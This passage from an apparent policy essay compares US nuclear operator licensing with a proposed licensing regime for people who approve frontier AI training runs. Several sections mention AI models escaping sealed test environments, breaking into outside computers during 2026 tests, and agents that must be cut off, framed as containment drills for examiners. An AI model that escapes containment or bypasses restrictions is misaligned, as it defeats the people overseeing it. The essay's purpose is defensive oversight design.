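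An AI company would struggle to follow these restrictions. It may have only a handful of people who understand its largest training runs well enough to write questions about them, and those same people would be training the candidates, working beside them, or taking the test. Either the regulator would have to write the examination, or companies would have to lend each other examiners and so reveal their methods.

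### What an authorizer's examination could contain

NRC examiners identify errors by comparing what an applicant did with an established standard, such as a plant procedure, a company policy or a regulation, rather than with their own idea of good judgment. An examination for authorizers would need similar written procedures, and a company that had none would have to write them before anyone could test its staff. Getting companies to write these procedures might be one of the more useful effects of introducing an examination.

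Reading evaluation results is the easiest subject to test, because many questions have definite answers. For example, an authorizer should know that 50 failed attempts at a dangerous task during testing do not prove that a model is incapable of it. If the attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of 5.8 percent would still fail all 50 about one time in twenty, since 0.942^50 ≈ 0.05. The same model would have a better than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts after release. NUREG-1021 recommends basing wrong answers on common misconceptions, and "the model cannot do the task" would be a good wrong answer to a question about these results. Candidates should also ask which checkpoint the testers used, what tools they gave the model, and how hard they tried to draw out its abilities.

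Responses to warning signs during a run are harder to test. In the K2 run, a knowledge score briefly dropped while the loss looked normal. With hindsight there was no need to pause the run, but a pause would have been reasonable, so an examiner could not fairly mark either answer wrong unless the company had a rule for such cases. The exam could still test what the candidate would check first and whether she understands that a normal loss does not rule out a problem.

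For authorizers, questions about the developer's safety commitments would correspond to the senior-only part of the reactor examination. Candidates would need to know what the company has promised to test for, what result triggers a stop, and why. As with the spent fuel rule, good questions would test whether candidates understand the reasons. For example, an examiner could ask whether a policy that requires the company to hold back a model that crosses some threshold also covers the copies researchers are already using internally. A candidate who had only memorized the threshold would not know. Such questions might also reveal cases the policy doesn't cover, which the company ought to find out before one arises.

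Containment settings suit a practical test. An examiner could give the candidate a test environment that has no direct internet access but can reach an internal software package server, which can reach the internet. The candidate would have to find this path and close it. Other tasks might be to revoke an AI agent's account, trace the jobs it has submitted, or block a run that exceeds its allowance. Each task has an observable result and, like the timed tasks in a reactor walkthrough, could have a time limit based on how long trained staff take. This part of the examination would probably do the most immediate good, given the 2026 cases in which models broke into outside computers during tests.

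Examiners need a simulated scenario to test a candidate's decision to stop a training run. A multiple-choice question can test whether someone knows the rule, but not what they would do when the evidence is incomplete and the chips are expensive. The instructor, who plays plant management in a reactor scenario, could here play an executive who points out that a competitor is about to release a model. Like the NRC, examiners should not penalize a cautious, orderly stop. But a candidate could then pass by stopping every run, so some scenarios should contain a harmless fault, and examiners should grade the candidate's reasons for stopping or continuing. A drill still cannot reproduce the fear of losing a job, so a good score would be only modest evidence of how someone would behave under real pressure.

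The examination would also need a policy on AI assistance. Reactor applicants may use their normal reference materials in the operating test, but they may not bring phones or tablets into either that test or the written one. Authorizers will use AI systems to read logs at work, so banning them from the practical part would make it unrealistic. But if candidates could use a capable model in the written part, it would show very little of what they know themselves.

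### What a simulator relies on

A plant-referenced simulator copies one specific plant, and the applicant uses that plant's own consoles and procedures. Its designers know which accidents to include. The examination outline for pressurized-water reactors, a common design, lists dozens of events, including a stuck control rod, a ruptured steam generator tube and a total loss of power. Engineers can calculate the behavior of neutrons, heat and water accurately enough for the simulator to respond realistically when an applicant does something unexpected.

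The rules require the company to test the simulator throughout its life against the plant's actual or predicted performance, correct discrepancies, and have the results of any unresolved test failures ready for the NRC before each operating test. Simulators still have limits. In one scenario the NRC reviewed, an applicant could fail a critical task only if certain instabilities developed in the cooling water, and a reviewer doubted that the simulator could produce them. If it could not, every applicant would have passed that task regardless of what they did.

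An AI company could meet the first of these conditions more easily than a nuclear plant could. The scheduler, monitoring screens and network controls are software, so the company can copy them exactly for candidates to practice on. It could also reproduce ordinary faults, because failed chips, corrupted data and jumps in the loss are frequent and the K2 Team has logged many of them. Developers can also predict the loss of a large run fairly well from smaller runs.

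Simulators of training runs lack an equivalent of reactor physics for the model itself. Nobody can calculate from a run's settings what the finished model will be able to do, or how it will behave once it has tools and an internet connection, so a simulator could show only its designers' guesses about that behavior. There have also been few accidents to learn from. Some break-ins have occurred during testing, but the events that most worry policy writers have not happened, so nobody can check a simulated version against a real one. Reactor simulators can cover accidents that the plant has never had because they calculate them from well-tested physics.

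### Replays, live models and drills

Replaying a past run would avoid the guesswork. An examiner could show a candidate the record of the sudden jump in the loss of the K2 Team's largest model, and ask whether to resume, how far to rewind, and whom to call. The candidate would face the same confusing data the team saw. But a recording cannot show what would have happened after a rewind the team never tried, whereas a reactor simulator can calculate the effects of a candidate's choices. Candidates might also recognize a published case, and the leading companies disclose too little about their runs for outsiders to build a good library. A regulator could collect records in confidence and, if the companies agreed, test one company's staff on another's mistakes.

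An examiner could plant a fault in the data or the reward, start training a small model, and let the candidate intervene. The live run would respond to the candidate's actions. Such runs would be cheap enough to repeat, and they would show whether the candidate can tell a broken machine from a badly designed reward. But Hugging Face found that small runs can mislead about large ones.

An AI licensing exam could use a real misbehaving system, whereas nobody would damage a real reactor core to test an operator. A company can copy an older model and put it in a sealed environment, where the candidate would watch it try to bypass its restrictions and have to contain it. However, an authorizer's hardest decisions concern a new model, which may behave differently from the older one. Misbehavior that engineers deliberately trained into a model may also be easier to detect than misbehavior that developed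 unnoticed.

Incident drills would test the candidate's organization as well as the candidate, including who notices the incident, who has the authority to cut access, and how soon the right people hear about it. The experience of reactor examiners suggests two precautions. In one scenario, the crew could not finish the relevant step of the emergency procedure without first completing the critical task, so nobody could fail it, and the NRC staff recommended an explicit rule that failure must be possible. The staff also reviewed 14 operating tests and found arbitrary time limits in three, including some justified only by management's agreement. For an AI drill, it would be even harder to justify giving a candidate ten minutes rather than thirty to cut off an agent. The limit could be based on a measurement, such as how long it takes to copy the model's parameters over the relevant connection.

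### How quickly the questions would age

Reactor examinations change slowly because reactors do. The NRC applies the version of NUREG-1021 that was in force six months before the examination. It published the twelfth revision in September 2021. After auditors found gaps in that revision, the agency set a target of June 30, 2028 for completing an update, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General. That would be almost seven years between revisions.

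Anthropic's three unreleased models of late 2026 arrived within four months. With a six-month lag, a candidate could be asked about tests the company no longer used and a model it had already replaced twice. Some content would not change, such as the statistics of a test with no successes and the principle that a sealed environment is only as secure as the servers it can reach. Questions about safety commitments, monitoring tools and lists of dangerous capabilities might need replacing several times a year.

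The NRC merged its two written examinations in 2022, but an AI regulator has reason to keep them separate. It could write one on lasting fundamentals without seeing any company's secrets, and revise it every year or two. This examination should have its own pass mark, so that candidates could not make up for weak fundamentals with knowledge of one company's systems. The second would cover the company's current models, commitments and controls, and examiners would write it shortly before use. As the NRC does in NUREG-1021, the regulator could set fixed rules for sampling topics and grading answers while the questions changed.

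The cost per candidate would be high. Reactor examinations average about twelve applicants each, and the NRC spends up to 283 staff hours developing most of them, while an AI company might have only three or four people to test. Inexpensive, frequent drills could do more of the testing than they do for reactors, where license holders already repeat an operating test every year. It may make sense to retest authorizers when a new model arrives.

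## Medical fitness, requalification and renewal

During her six-year license, an operator must stay healthy, sober and in practice, and keep passing tests. Most of these duties come from Part 55. The rules on drugs, alcohol and fatigue are mainly in Part 26 of the same title, and they also cover many plant workers who don't operate the controls.

### The physician and Form 396

*Part 55—Operators' Licenses* (eCFR) requires every applicant to have a medical examination and every license holder to have another every two years. The physician decides whether the person's health could interfere with her duties or lead to errors that endanger the public. A representative of the plant certifies on NRC Form 396 that a physician examined the applicant and that she is fit. The NRC relies on this certificate and does not conduct its own medical examinations. The plant keeps the medical records and must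 produce them if the NRC asks.

Part 55 does not list disqualifying illnesses. A medically unfit operator might collapse at the controls during an emergency, when the rest of the crew is already busy, or might seem well but misread an alarm.

An applicant who falls short of the medical standard may still get a license. The plant can send the NRC the medical evidence and ask for a conditional license, and the NRC can add conditions to make up for the problem, such as wearing glasses or working only when another operator is present. If the NRC turns her down on medical grounds, she can send a further medical report at any time.

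When a license holder develops a permanent physical or mental condition that puts her below the standard, the plant must notify the NRC within 30 days of learning of the diagnosis. A temporary injury such as a broken wrist would not count. Because the deadline depends on the plant knowing, a condition the operator hides could go unreported until the next biennial examination, or longer.

Plants submit Form 396 with applications for new or upgraded licenses, with each six-year renewal, and when they report a disability, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Medical Exam Form for Nuclear Workers*. The NRC therefore receives no form for a healthy operator's mid-license examinations. It expects about 1,862 responses a year, each taking a little over an hour. With about 3,950 license holders, renewals should account for roughly 660 of these, and new applicants for perhaps 400 or 500 more. Many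 of the rest are probably reports of changes in an operator's health, which would make such changes fairly common.

### Drugs, alcohol and tiredness

Operators may not drink alcohol inside a power plant's protected area, and may not use, possess or sell illegal drugs anywhere. They also may not do licensed work while impaired by any substance, including cold medicine or prescription drugs. Operators at power reactors must take part in their plant's drug and alcohol testing program, and they can lose their license if they test positive.

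Part 26 sets the random testing rate at 50 percent a year, so a plant with 400 covered workers runs about 200 random tests a year. The same person can be picked more than once, so if each draw is independent, an operator has about a 39 percent chance (1 − e^−0.5) of being tested at least once in a year and about a 95 percent chance over a six-year license.

The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would halve the random drug and alcohol testing rate for most plant employees but keep it at 50 percent for licensed operators, security staff, people who run the testing program, and supervisors of safety-related work. The agency bases the change on about 35 years of results, in which contractors tested positive two to three times as often as employees. According to Moltzen's *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations* (2026),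 New York's state government objected that the NRC had not backed the cut with a substantive analysis. Plants recorded 1,174 failures in 2025, the most in five years, and caught a record 293 people trying to cheat on the tests.

One of the people who failed in 2025 was a licensed operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee. His employer tested him at random on July 17, during a training week. Two days later, before the result was back, he performed licensed duties. On July 28 the laboratory reported cocaine metabolites well above the federal cutoff, and he tested positive again two months later when he tried to regain access to the plant. No supervisor had found a reason to test him, so his case is good evidence that random testing catches people whom colleagues miss. It also shows a limit of laboratory testing, which took 11 days to identify him.

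The NRC estimates that cheating accounts for 25 to 30 percent of drug testing violations each year, mostly by people who hand in a sample that isn't theirs, such as synthetic urine. Workers normally give urine samples in private, so the agency wants to let plants test saliva instead, which a collector can watch them provide.

Nuclear plants have had specific rules on fatigue since 2008. According to the NRC's *Fitness-for-Duty Programs*, plants must manage fatigue among everyone with unescorted access to the protected area and control the working hours of the smaller group whose work could most affect public safety. Plants still need some of their crew during a hurricane, so the June proposal would let them replace the ordinary limits with other fatigue controls for up to 60 days when events trap staff on site. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the proposal would also allow a remote professional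 to assess a worker's fatigue by video, but only with a trained person in the room, because a camera cannot detect the smell of alcohol.

### Requalification

A plant must run a continuous requalification program for its operators in cycles of no more than 24 months. During each cycle, the operators attend lectures, train on the job, and take a comprehensive written examination on the same subjects as their licensing examination. They also take an operating test every year.

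Part 55 lists 27 maneuvers and malfunctions for requalification training. Operators must go through 12 of them every year, including startup, shutdown, large power changes, and the loss of cooling water or electrical power. They must go through the other 15, such as a control rod that won't move or a broken steam line, every two years. Operators can do the dangerous ones on a simulator, and a senior operator gets credit for directing a maneuver that someone else performs. Operators must also keep up with changes to the plant's design, procedures and license. In place of these requirements, the NRC can approve a program that the plant derives from an analysis of the job.

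The plant normally writes and gives these tests itself. The NRC accepts the plant's report that an operator passed, although it can choose to run the tests instead. An operator who does badly goes into an accelerated program. If she misses or fails a required test, the NRC may require extra training, and proof that she completed it, before she returns to licensed work. The NRC also tells plants they should notify its regional office when they suspend an operator from requalification. It then writes to the plant, with a copy to the operator, explaining what it expects for her return.

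### Staying active

An operator needs an active license to take a shift. Besides passing the tests, she must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter to keep it active. That is 56 or 60 hours, about 11 percent of a full-time job, so an instructor or manager can stay active by working roughly one shift every two weeks.

If she falls short, her license remains valid but she cannot use it. She has to complete 40 hours of shift work under the direction of an active license holder, including a full tour of the plant and the shift handovers. A company representative then certifies that her qualifications are current. The certificate stays at the plant, where inspectors can check it.

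For research and other non-power reactors the minimum is four hours a quarter, and six supervised hours are enough to return.

The 56 hours on shift required by the rule for power plants give an operator almost no practice with emergencies, because most shifts at a well-run reactor are uneventful. She gets that practice on the simulator. The shifts probably do more to keep her up to date on the plant's current condition, including which pump is out for repair and what the last crew was worried about.

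### Renewal, and Duke Energy's objection

An operator's license lasts six years, but it ends early if the plant decides she no longer needs it. If she applies for renewal at least 30 days before it expires, the license stays in force until the NRC decides. She has to report roughly how many hours she has operated the plant, and her employer has to certify her health and that she has completed requalification. Under the eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, the NRC must also find that the plant still needs her and that her record is satisfactory, taking into account any violations or letters of reprimand.

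An operator who changes plants needs a new license. The NRC can waive some or all of the examination if she has had extensive experience at a comparable plant in the previous two years, has learned the new plant's procedures, and is competent to run it.

In 2025 the NRC asked for comments on the paperwork that Part 55 generates. Staff emailed eight organizations and got no reply, but Duke Energy, a large utility, responded to the public notice. Duke argued that individual renewals duplicate an inspection that the NRC already does every two years, which reviews how each plant maintains its operators' licenses, including their requalification results and any restrictions. It suggested granting renewals at the time of that inspection, dropping the separate form that each operator files every six years, and removing the signatures.

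The NRC agreed that its inspections cover these subjects, but replied that Part 55 requires the form, so only a new rule could remove it. It said it would consider the comment while drafting one. The September 2026 overhaul described by gHale may be that rule. The NRC was more accommodating about signatures, since it already accepts electronic ones through its own submission system.

Duke's argument is good, even though the company benefits from less paperwork. The NRC responded on procedural grounds and did not identify any problem that it would find through the renewal form but miss in an inspection. The better defense of renewal is that it makes the NRC consider each operator's record, whereas an inspector reviewing a whole program may never open a particular operator's file.

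Unlike the NRC, a new AI regulator would have no inspection program for renewal to duplicate, so renewal might be its only regular review of an authorizer. Once inspectors were visiting AI companies every year or two, the regulator could adopt Duke's suggestion and renew licenses during those visits.

### Would authorizers need a medical examination?

Launching a training run rarely requires a decision within seconds. If an authorizer has a heart attack the morning after she approves a run, the monitoring software keeps restarting the job within its limits and a colleague makes the next decision. The company can also make absences harmless by having a run save a checkpoint and pause if it reaches a decision point when no license holder is available.

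The NRC has proposed a similar distinction among reactors. Its draft Part 57, published in May 2026, covers microreactors and other designs whose accidents would have small consequences. According to Pillsbury, a company could design its own fitness-for-duty program if it showed either that the radiation dose would stay within 1 rem without any operator action after an accident began, or that no credible mistake by an operator or maintenance worker could push the dose above 1 rem.

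A training run could probably meet the AI equivalent of the condition about operator action, because no serious harm follows if the authorizer is unavailable for a day. It would be much harder to show that no credible mistake could do serious harm, since an authorizer who approves the wrong release or opens the wrong network connection could cause irreversible damage. There is therefore little reason to guard against an authorizer's sudden collapse, but still good reason to worry about bad judgment.

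A medical examination is a poor way to detect bad judgment. Part 55 does cover mental conditions, and a serious illness could distort someone's decisions about a model, but colleagues who read a licensee's approvals every week are more likely to notice than a doctor who sees the licensee every two years. Compulsory examinations might even make things worse if people avoided treatment for depression or addiction because they feared losing their authority.

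US disability law would be another obstacle, because it generally allows medical examinations of current employees only when the job justifies them. A nuclear plant can justify them because an operator may have to act at once in an emergency. An AI company would struggle to find an equivalent reason to examine someone who reviews documents and approves a run. Congress could settle the legal question by requiring examinations in a licensing statute, but it would still need a reason to require them.

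The case for a medical examination is strongest for the person on call to cut off an AI agent that has escaped its test environment, because minutes could matter. But a second person on call would protect against illness, a dead phone and a missed alarm without requiring anyone's medical history. A sensible AI rule would drop the routine examination. It could keep a duty to step aside when unwell, and copy the Part 26 requirement that a plant immediately take anyone who appears impaired off covered work.

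### Fatigue and impairment

Tiredness is a more likely problem for AI staff than illness. Training runs can fail at night, and the weeks before a release are busy. A tired authorizer may approve a return to an earlier checkpoint or a changed setting just to make the problem go away.

Time pressure is weaker than it looks, though. If the 278-hour run described earlier sat idle for eight hours while the authorizer slept, it would take about 3 percent longer. A reactor plant needs an exception to its working-hour limits for storms because somebody must always be in the control room, but an AI company can nearly always pause a run. A strict rule could therefore bar license holders from approving interventions after a set number of hours on duty, even if the job had to wait for someone rested. Companies would dislike this, and some would get more people licensed, which would be good.

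Random drug testing is harder to justify. A reactor operator's mistake can take effect before anyone else sees it, but approval to start a training run usually comes after weeks of preparation, and several other people will have read the proposal. Opening a network connection is quicker and needs fewer people, but requiring a second person's consent would guard against both impaired decisions and honest mistakes.

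Random drug testing would also work poorly at companies with few authorizers. At a 50 percent rate, a company with four authorizers would run two random tests a year, and after the second, everyone would know that no more were coming until January. The NRC expects the same problem at small reactors and proposes that they join a shared pool from which an outside administrator picks names throughout the year, as independent truck drivers already do. AI companies could also share a pool if a legislature decided that random testing was worthwhile. Without evidence that drug use has affected decisions about AI models, testing when there is a specific reason for concern seems enough.

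### Money and insiders

The conditions on a reactor operator's license do not cover her finances, but an authorizer's finances could matter a great deal. Many AI staff own shares in their employer, and delaying a release can affect the share value, bonuses and the next round of investment. Utility operators' jobs also depend on the plant running, but one cautious power reduction is unlikely to change an operator's wealth.

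Having people disclose a conflict of interest and withdraw from the decision would not work here, since nearly everyone at the company qualified to authorize a run would have the same conflict. Hiring authorizers with no shares would help a little, though they would still depend on the company for their salaries. It may be more practical to ban bonuses tied to a launch date and to bar authorizers from selling shares for some period around their decisions. A regulator could ask about authorizers' pay and shareholdings at every license renewal, because these would change as the company grew.

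Insider risk is a separate problem. Someone might steal a model's parameters, sabotage a run, or give in to threats from a criminal group or a foreign government. Part 55 has only a few relevant rules, such as the requirement that operators report a felony conviction to the NRC within 30 days. Part 26 goes further, because its stated aims include reasonable assurance that workers are trustworthy and reliable. The Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program, which screens people in sensitive nuclear weapons jobs, is probably the closer comparison, since theft and sabotage are among the main dangers there too.

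Screening only authorizers would miss most of the risk, because an engineer who can copy the parameters is dangerous to the company whether or not she has the authority to start a run. Part 26 covers everyone who can enter the protected area unescorted and adds stricter controls for a few. An AI company could similarly run background checks on everyone who can reach the parameters or the network controls, and deeper, repeated checks on the people who can override the safeguards. Security rules would set out those checks, and the authorizer's license would require its holder to have passed them.

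### Keeping in practice with two runs a year

If a company started two frontier pretraining runs a year and had four authorizers who took turns, each would approve one launch every two years. They could not meet a requirement of seven shifts a quarter if only launches counted, but they could easily meet it if time spent near the scheduler counted as a shift.

A rule that counted only approvals would have a worse fault, because it would give an authorizer close to losing her active status a small personal reason to let a doubtful run go ahead. Refusals should therefore count as much as approvals, and so should reviews that end in a request for more tests.

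The lighter rule for research reactors is a better starting point. A similar rule could require an authorizer to spend a few hours each quarter on real decisions, including rewinds, changes to settings, internal deployment and internet access for agents. If there were too few, she could make up the time with drills or replays of past runs. This would identify executives who hold a license without doing the work.

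After a lapse, six supervised hours might be enough if they covered the right things. Instead of touring a plant, the returning operator would review the current models' test results, the agents' allowances, the network permissions and any unresolved incidents with an active license holder. Most of these would have changed during a six-month leave.

### Retesting when the models change

If new models kept coming out at Anthropic's rate of three in four months, 18 would be released during a single 24-month requalification cycle. An authorizer could pass her written examination and then spend almost two years approving the use of systems that did not exist when she took it. Annual operating tests would help, but about nine new models would still come out between tests.

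The requirement to keep up with changes at the plant is more useful here than the requalification schedule. Before first approving anything involving a new model, an authorizer could have to pass a short test on what the model can do, how it misbehaved in testing, and which safety commitments apply to it. At 18 models in two years, she would take a test about every six weeks. If each took an hour, that would be a small burden for someone with this much responsibility.

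If a new model triggered the test, the company could avoid it by calling the model an update. The regulator would need a measurable definition of a new model, such as a given rise in capability scores or the start of a new pretraining run. It would also have to require the test after changes that don't alter the model, such as a new safety policy or a new system for isolating test environments. Testing on the fundamentals could stay on the longer cycle.

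Six years is too long for the license itself. Someone licensed at the end of 2020 would renew at the end of 2026, having passed her original examination almost two years before ChatGPT was released. A two-year term would fit better, and the regulator would review her record three times in six years instead of once.

When a license holder changes employers, it makes sense to end the part of her license that covers the old company's systems. The regulator could let her carry over the part on fundamentals without repeating it if she had worked as an authorizer in the previous year or so, under a waiver modeled on the NRC's.

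An AI regulator should not copy the provision that ends a license when the employer decides its holder no longer needs one. At a nuclear plant, the provision mostly applies to operators who have been transferred or promoted. At an AI company, executives could use it against an authorizer who had just refused to approve a run, without accusing her of anything. The regulator could require the company to give written reasons and could ask the authorizer for her account before closing her file.

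## Who certifies: the regulator, the employer or a professional body

The NRC issues every license under Part 55, but plants write most of the examinations and run requalification, while the agency approves and inspects their work. An AI regulator would also need to share the work with the companies it regulates, because most people who understand frontier training runs work there. It could not leave everything to them, because a license would then mean little more than a job title.

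### How plants came to write the tests

In the mid-1990s the NRC tried having plants prepare the examinations. The trial tested 146 applicants (NRC, 1997), and the commissioners then told their staff to justify the change and answer questions about it. A rule proposed in August 1997 would have required every power plant to write its own examinations and grade the written part. The final rule of April 1999 allowed this but did not require it, according to the NRC's *History of Rulemaking Activities for Operator Licensing*.

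The option of having the regulator write a power plant's examination seems to suit the regulator as well as the plants, because the few it still writes each year keep its examiners in practice. Examiners who had never written an examination would probably be worse at spotting a weak one.

### What the work costs

The NRC estimates that reactor owners spend 171,299 hours a year on the paperwork and testing that Part 55 requires. That work is spread across 94 training programs, 63 at power plants and 31 at research and other non-power reactors, and averages about 1,822 hours per program, or roughly one full-time employee. The agency puts the total cost at $54.3 million, about $578,000 per program, using the $317 an hour it charges for its own professional staff. Plant instructors may well cost less. At $100 an hour, the total would be $17.1 million, or about $182,000 per program.

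The average also combines power plants with research reactors. Because the NRC writes all the examinations for research reactors, most of the hours must fall on the power plants. If power plants accounted for all the hours, each power program would spend about 2,719 hours a year. The total leaves out the application and medical forms, which the NRC counts separately, and the cost of buying and running simulators.

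The NRC's *Information Collection* (2025) counts 350 reports a year, which account for 149,618 of the hours plants spend. Each report takes about 427 hours, far longer than an ordinary form, and examinations probably make up most of the burden. The agency itself spends another 28,827 hours, equivalent to about 16 full-time employees. Plants therefore spend almost six hours for every hour the regulator does.

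The plants' share averages about 43 hours a year for each of some 3,950 license holders. An AI company could not expect a figure that low, since an examination takes about as long to write for four candidates as for twelve. If a developer with four authorizers needed the same 1,822 hours as an average reactor program, it would spend about 455 hours on each. The total would still be one employee's salary, a small expense for any company that can afford a frontier training run.

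### When the NRC stops examining individuals

Part 53 gives companies a larger share of the work. The NRC finalized it more than a year before Congress's deadline (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026) and published it on March 30, 2026. Its use is optional (eCFR, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, 2026), so a company can still build a plant under the older rules.

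The new framework sorts plants into two classes. Operators at an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility" need individual licenses, much as they do under Part 55, while operators at a "self-reliant-mitigation facility" hold a general license. The law firm Perkins Coie calls the second class a significant innovation.

To count as self-reliant, a plant must meet the conditions in section 53.800, reproduced in full on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations. The plant must stay within the NRC's safety limits without anyone acting to contain an accident, and both its risk assessment and its allocation of safety functions between people and machines must support this. No credible human error, whether a wrong action or a missed one, may disable the safety features. No equipment failure may require someone to operate them by hand, and the extra layers of protection may not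 depend on important human actions. The NRC decides whether a design qualifies when it licenses the plant. Any plant that has not qualified belongs to the stricter class.

A small reactor that shuts itself down as it heats up and then loses its remaining heat to the surrounding air might meet these conditions, but a plant where someone has to open a valve within an hour would not.

| | Part 55, power reactors | Part 53, individual license | Part 53, general license |
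|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the initial examination | Usually the plant, sometimes the NRC | The plant | The plant |
| Does the NRC approve each test in advance? | Yes | Yes | No, only the examination program |
| Who gives the examination | The plant or the NRC gives the written part; the NRC gives the operating test | The NRC, or the plant if the NRC allows it | The plant |
| Who decides on each person | The NRC | The NRC | The plant, by giving her the job |
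| Medical examination | Every two years | Every two years | None in the operator rules |
| Requalification tests | Written test each cycle of up to 24 months, operating test every year | Complete test at least every 24 months | At an interval in the approved program |
| When the license ends | After six years, or on leaving the job | After six years, or on leaving the job | On leaving the job |

Even the stricter class gives plants more responsibility than Part 55 does. If the NRC lets a plant run the whole examination, the agency only approves the test beforehand, reads the graded papers and decides whether to issue the license. Plants also propose their own rules for keeping operators in practice, instead of having to meet a fixed number of shifts per quarter.

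Under the general license, the company trains and tests its operators in a program that the NRC has approved. It can waive the examination for an individual if the program provides for that. It must ensure that operators can perform eight kinds of task, including shutting the reactor down, judging emergency conditions and notifying the authorities. It keeps the operators in its drug-testing and security programs, and once a year it sends the NRC their names, with all additions and deletions. It must also ensure that the plant still meets the conditions in section 53.800.

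Operators no longer apply to the NRC individually, and the NRC no longer tests them, relies on medical certificates or renews their licenses. It can still observe the examinations, demand information from a particular operator, and suspend the general license for that operator alone. The plant must give operators the means to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they work, and its staffing plan must provide for continuous monitoring.

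Whether a reactor falls in this class depends on what its operator has to do in an accident. A large reactor could therefore qualify in principle, while a small one that needs a person to act would not. By this logic, examination by the state matters most where safety depends on the operator's actions. Where it doesn't, the NRC focuses on the design and the company's program.

The NRC writes all the operator examinations for research reactors, even though these are among the least dangerous reactors. Their owners include Reed College in Oregon, which can hardly keep a staff of examination writers. So who writes the examinations seems to depend partly on what the employer can manage. A university or small company that wanted to train a large model would probably need an AI regulator to write its examinations too.

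### The proposals for microreactors and existing plants

The NRC's draft Part 57 rule, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (May 2026), would cover reactors that produce from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts. Manufacturers hope to build them in factories and ship them in large numbers. The draft puts operator licensing and human factors in their own subpart. It would also give companies a general license to start some construction work without a permit if the NRC had already approved the design. Comments closed on June 15, and an executive order set November 23 as the deadline for the final rule.

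The NRC would struggle to keep examining operators individually if microreactors sold well. It now spends about 307 hours a year on Part 55 information for each training program. At that rate, 500 microreactors with separate programs would take about 153,000 hours a year, more than five times the present total. Identical reactors could share a program, which would greatly reduce the figure, but the NRC would still have a strong reason to examine programs instead of people.

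The September 2026 proposal (docket NRC-2025-1138) would apply to existing plants, and the NRC said while drafting it that its scope included Part 55. *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), a set of NRC slides from February, estimated that the proposal would come out in April. gHale lists ten changes, including added flexibility for control-room staff, but does not specify whether that flexibility concerns crew sizes, examinations or renewals. The NRC posted the full text, allowed 30 days for comments after publication in the Federal Register, and planned a virtual public meeting.

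Part 53 suggests what "flexibility" might involve. The law firm K&L Gates notes in *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026) that the NRC has long considered different staffing for small plants and plants with several reactor modules, but that these approaches required exemptions from the older rules. Part 53 lets a company base its staffing on an analysis of the plant. One plausible reading of the September proposal is that it would extend that choice to other plants, which would change who is in the control room more than how the NRC tests them.

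### Britain, Canada and the power grid

In Britain, the employer, not the regulator, authorizes individual reactor operators. The Office for Nuclear Regulation licenses the site, and standard condition 12 of that license requires the company to appoint "duly authorised persons" to control and supervise operations that may affect safety. The company selects, trains and assesses them. Inspectors check these arrangements, and if the regulator notifies the company that it considers someone unfit, the company must stop using that person in the role.

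An AI version of the British system would be quick to set up because the regulator would not need an examination first. Each developer would name its authorizers and explain how it chose them, and the regulator could object to any of them. But the British system works through the site license, which a company needs to operate. Without a similar license to enforce, an AI regulator could do little more than keep a list of names. A developer could also quietly replace an authorizer who refused too many runs, and the regulator would have to notice and ask why.

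Canada's system is closer to the American one. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission certifies named people for particular control-room jobs, although the plants train and examine the candidates to the regulator's requirements. It also certifies each plant's responsible health physicist, who oversees radiation protection and does not work the controls. This is a useful precedent for AI because a developer's head of safety testing may never approve a run, but an authorizer who relies on bad test results will make bad decisions however well she did on her own examination. Canada's approach would let a regulator certify both without licensing the whole safety team.

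The American power grid has a separate certifying body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). This nonprofit, overseen by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, writes and enforces reliability standards that require grid companies to staff their real-time control desks with people who hold a NERC certificate. Candidates take a general examination on running an interconnected grid, then keep the certificate current through continuing education. The certificate stays valid when the holder changes employers, and the new employer trains her on the local system.

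NERC's arrangement would suit a fundamentals examination common to all AI developers. It would also make authorizers a little less dependent on their employers, because an authorizer who resigned in protest would keep a qualification they could use at a rival developer. Its weakness is that its continuing education requirement mostly records course attendance. This is adequate for grid operators partly because the physics of the grid does not change, but AI models change too fast for it to be adequate for authorizers.

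American utilities also check one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. INPO sends teams to review plants and runs the accreditation of their training programs. It does not license operators, but the NRC's rules take accreditation into account, for instance by letting accredited plants set how long an applicant spends on shift.

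INPO's members have reasons to cooperate that AI developers lack. Most utilities sell power in different regions, so a reviewer from another company is seldom a competitor, and a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard the methods a reviewer would need to see. A disaster at one would have political consequences for all of them, but each may also hope to gain customers from a rival's disaster. The Frontier Model Forum could perhaps accredit training courses for authorizers in subjects that involve no secrets, such as the statistics of testing or incident handling. Judging how a company prepares people to approve its newest model would require an outsider trusted by every company.

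### Finding examiners who are independent

An AI regulator would need very few examiners. If six developers each had two examinations a year, and each examination took the 283 hours that the NRC allows for developing most of its own, the total would be 3,396 hours. That is about two people's work, and it would cost around $1.1 million at the NRC's rate of $317 an hour. If each examination took five times as long, the regulator would need about ten people.

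Hiring those ten would be the hard part. The NRC can recruit from decades of licensed operators, but it still has to ration its examiners, and it lists sharing them across the country among its recent improvements. People who have run a frontier training job are scarcer, and a developer can pay them far more than a government can. A regulator could borrow staff from developers for a year or two, as long as they never examined candidates from their former employer and could not return there soon afterward. It could also split the examining by subject, since a security specialist who doesn't know how to pretrain a model can still judge whether a candidate closed a network path.

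The small number of companies also makes it harder to notice when a test is too easy. The NRC can compare 63 power programs and ask why one has better results than the rest. An AI regulator might see four candidates a year from a company. If each had a 94 percent chance of passing, about the rate for first-time reactor applicants, all four would pass in 78 percent of years. If each had only a 70 percent chance on a properly strict test, all four would still pass in about one year out of four. The regulator could learn very little from a single year's results, so it would have to read the questions and watch the tests.

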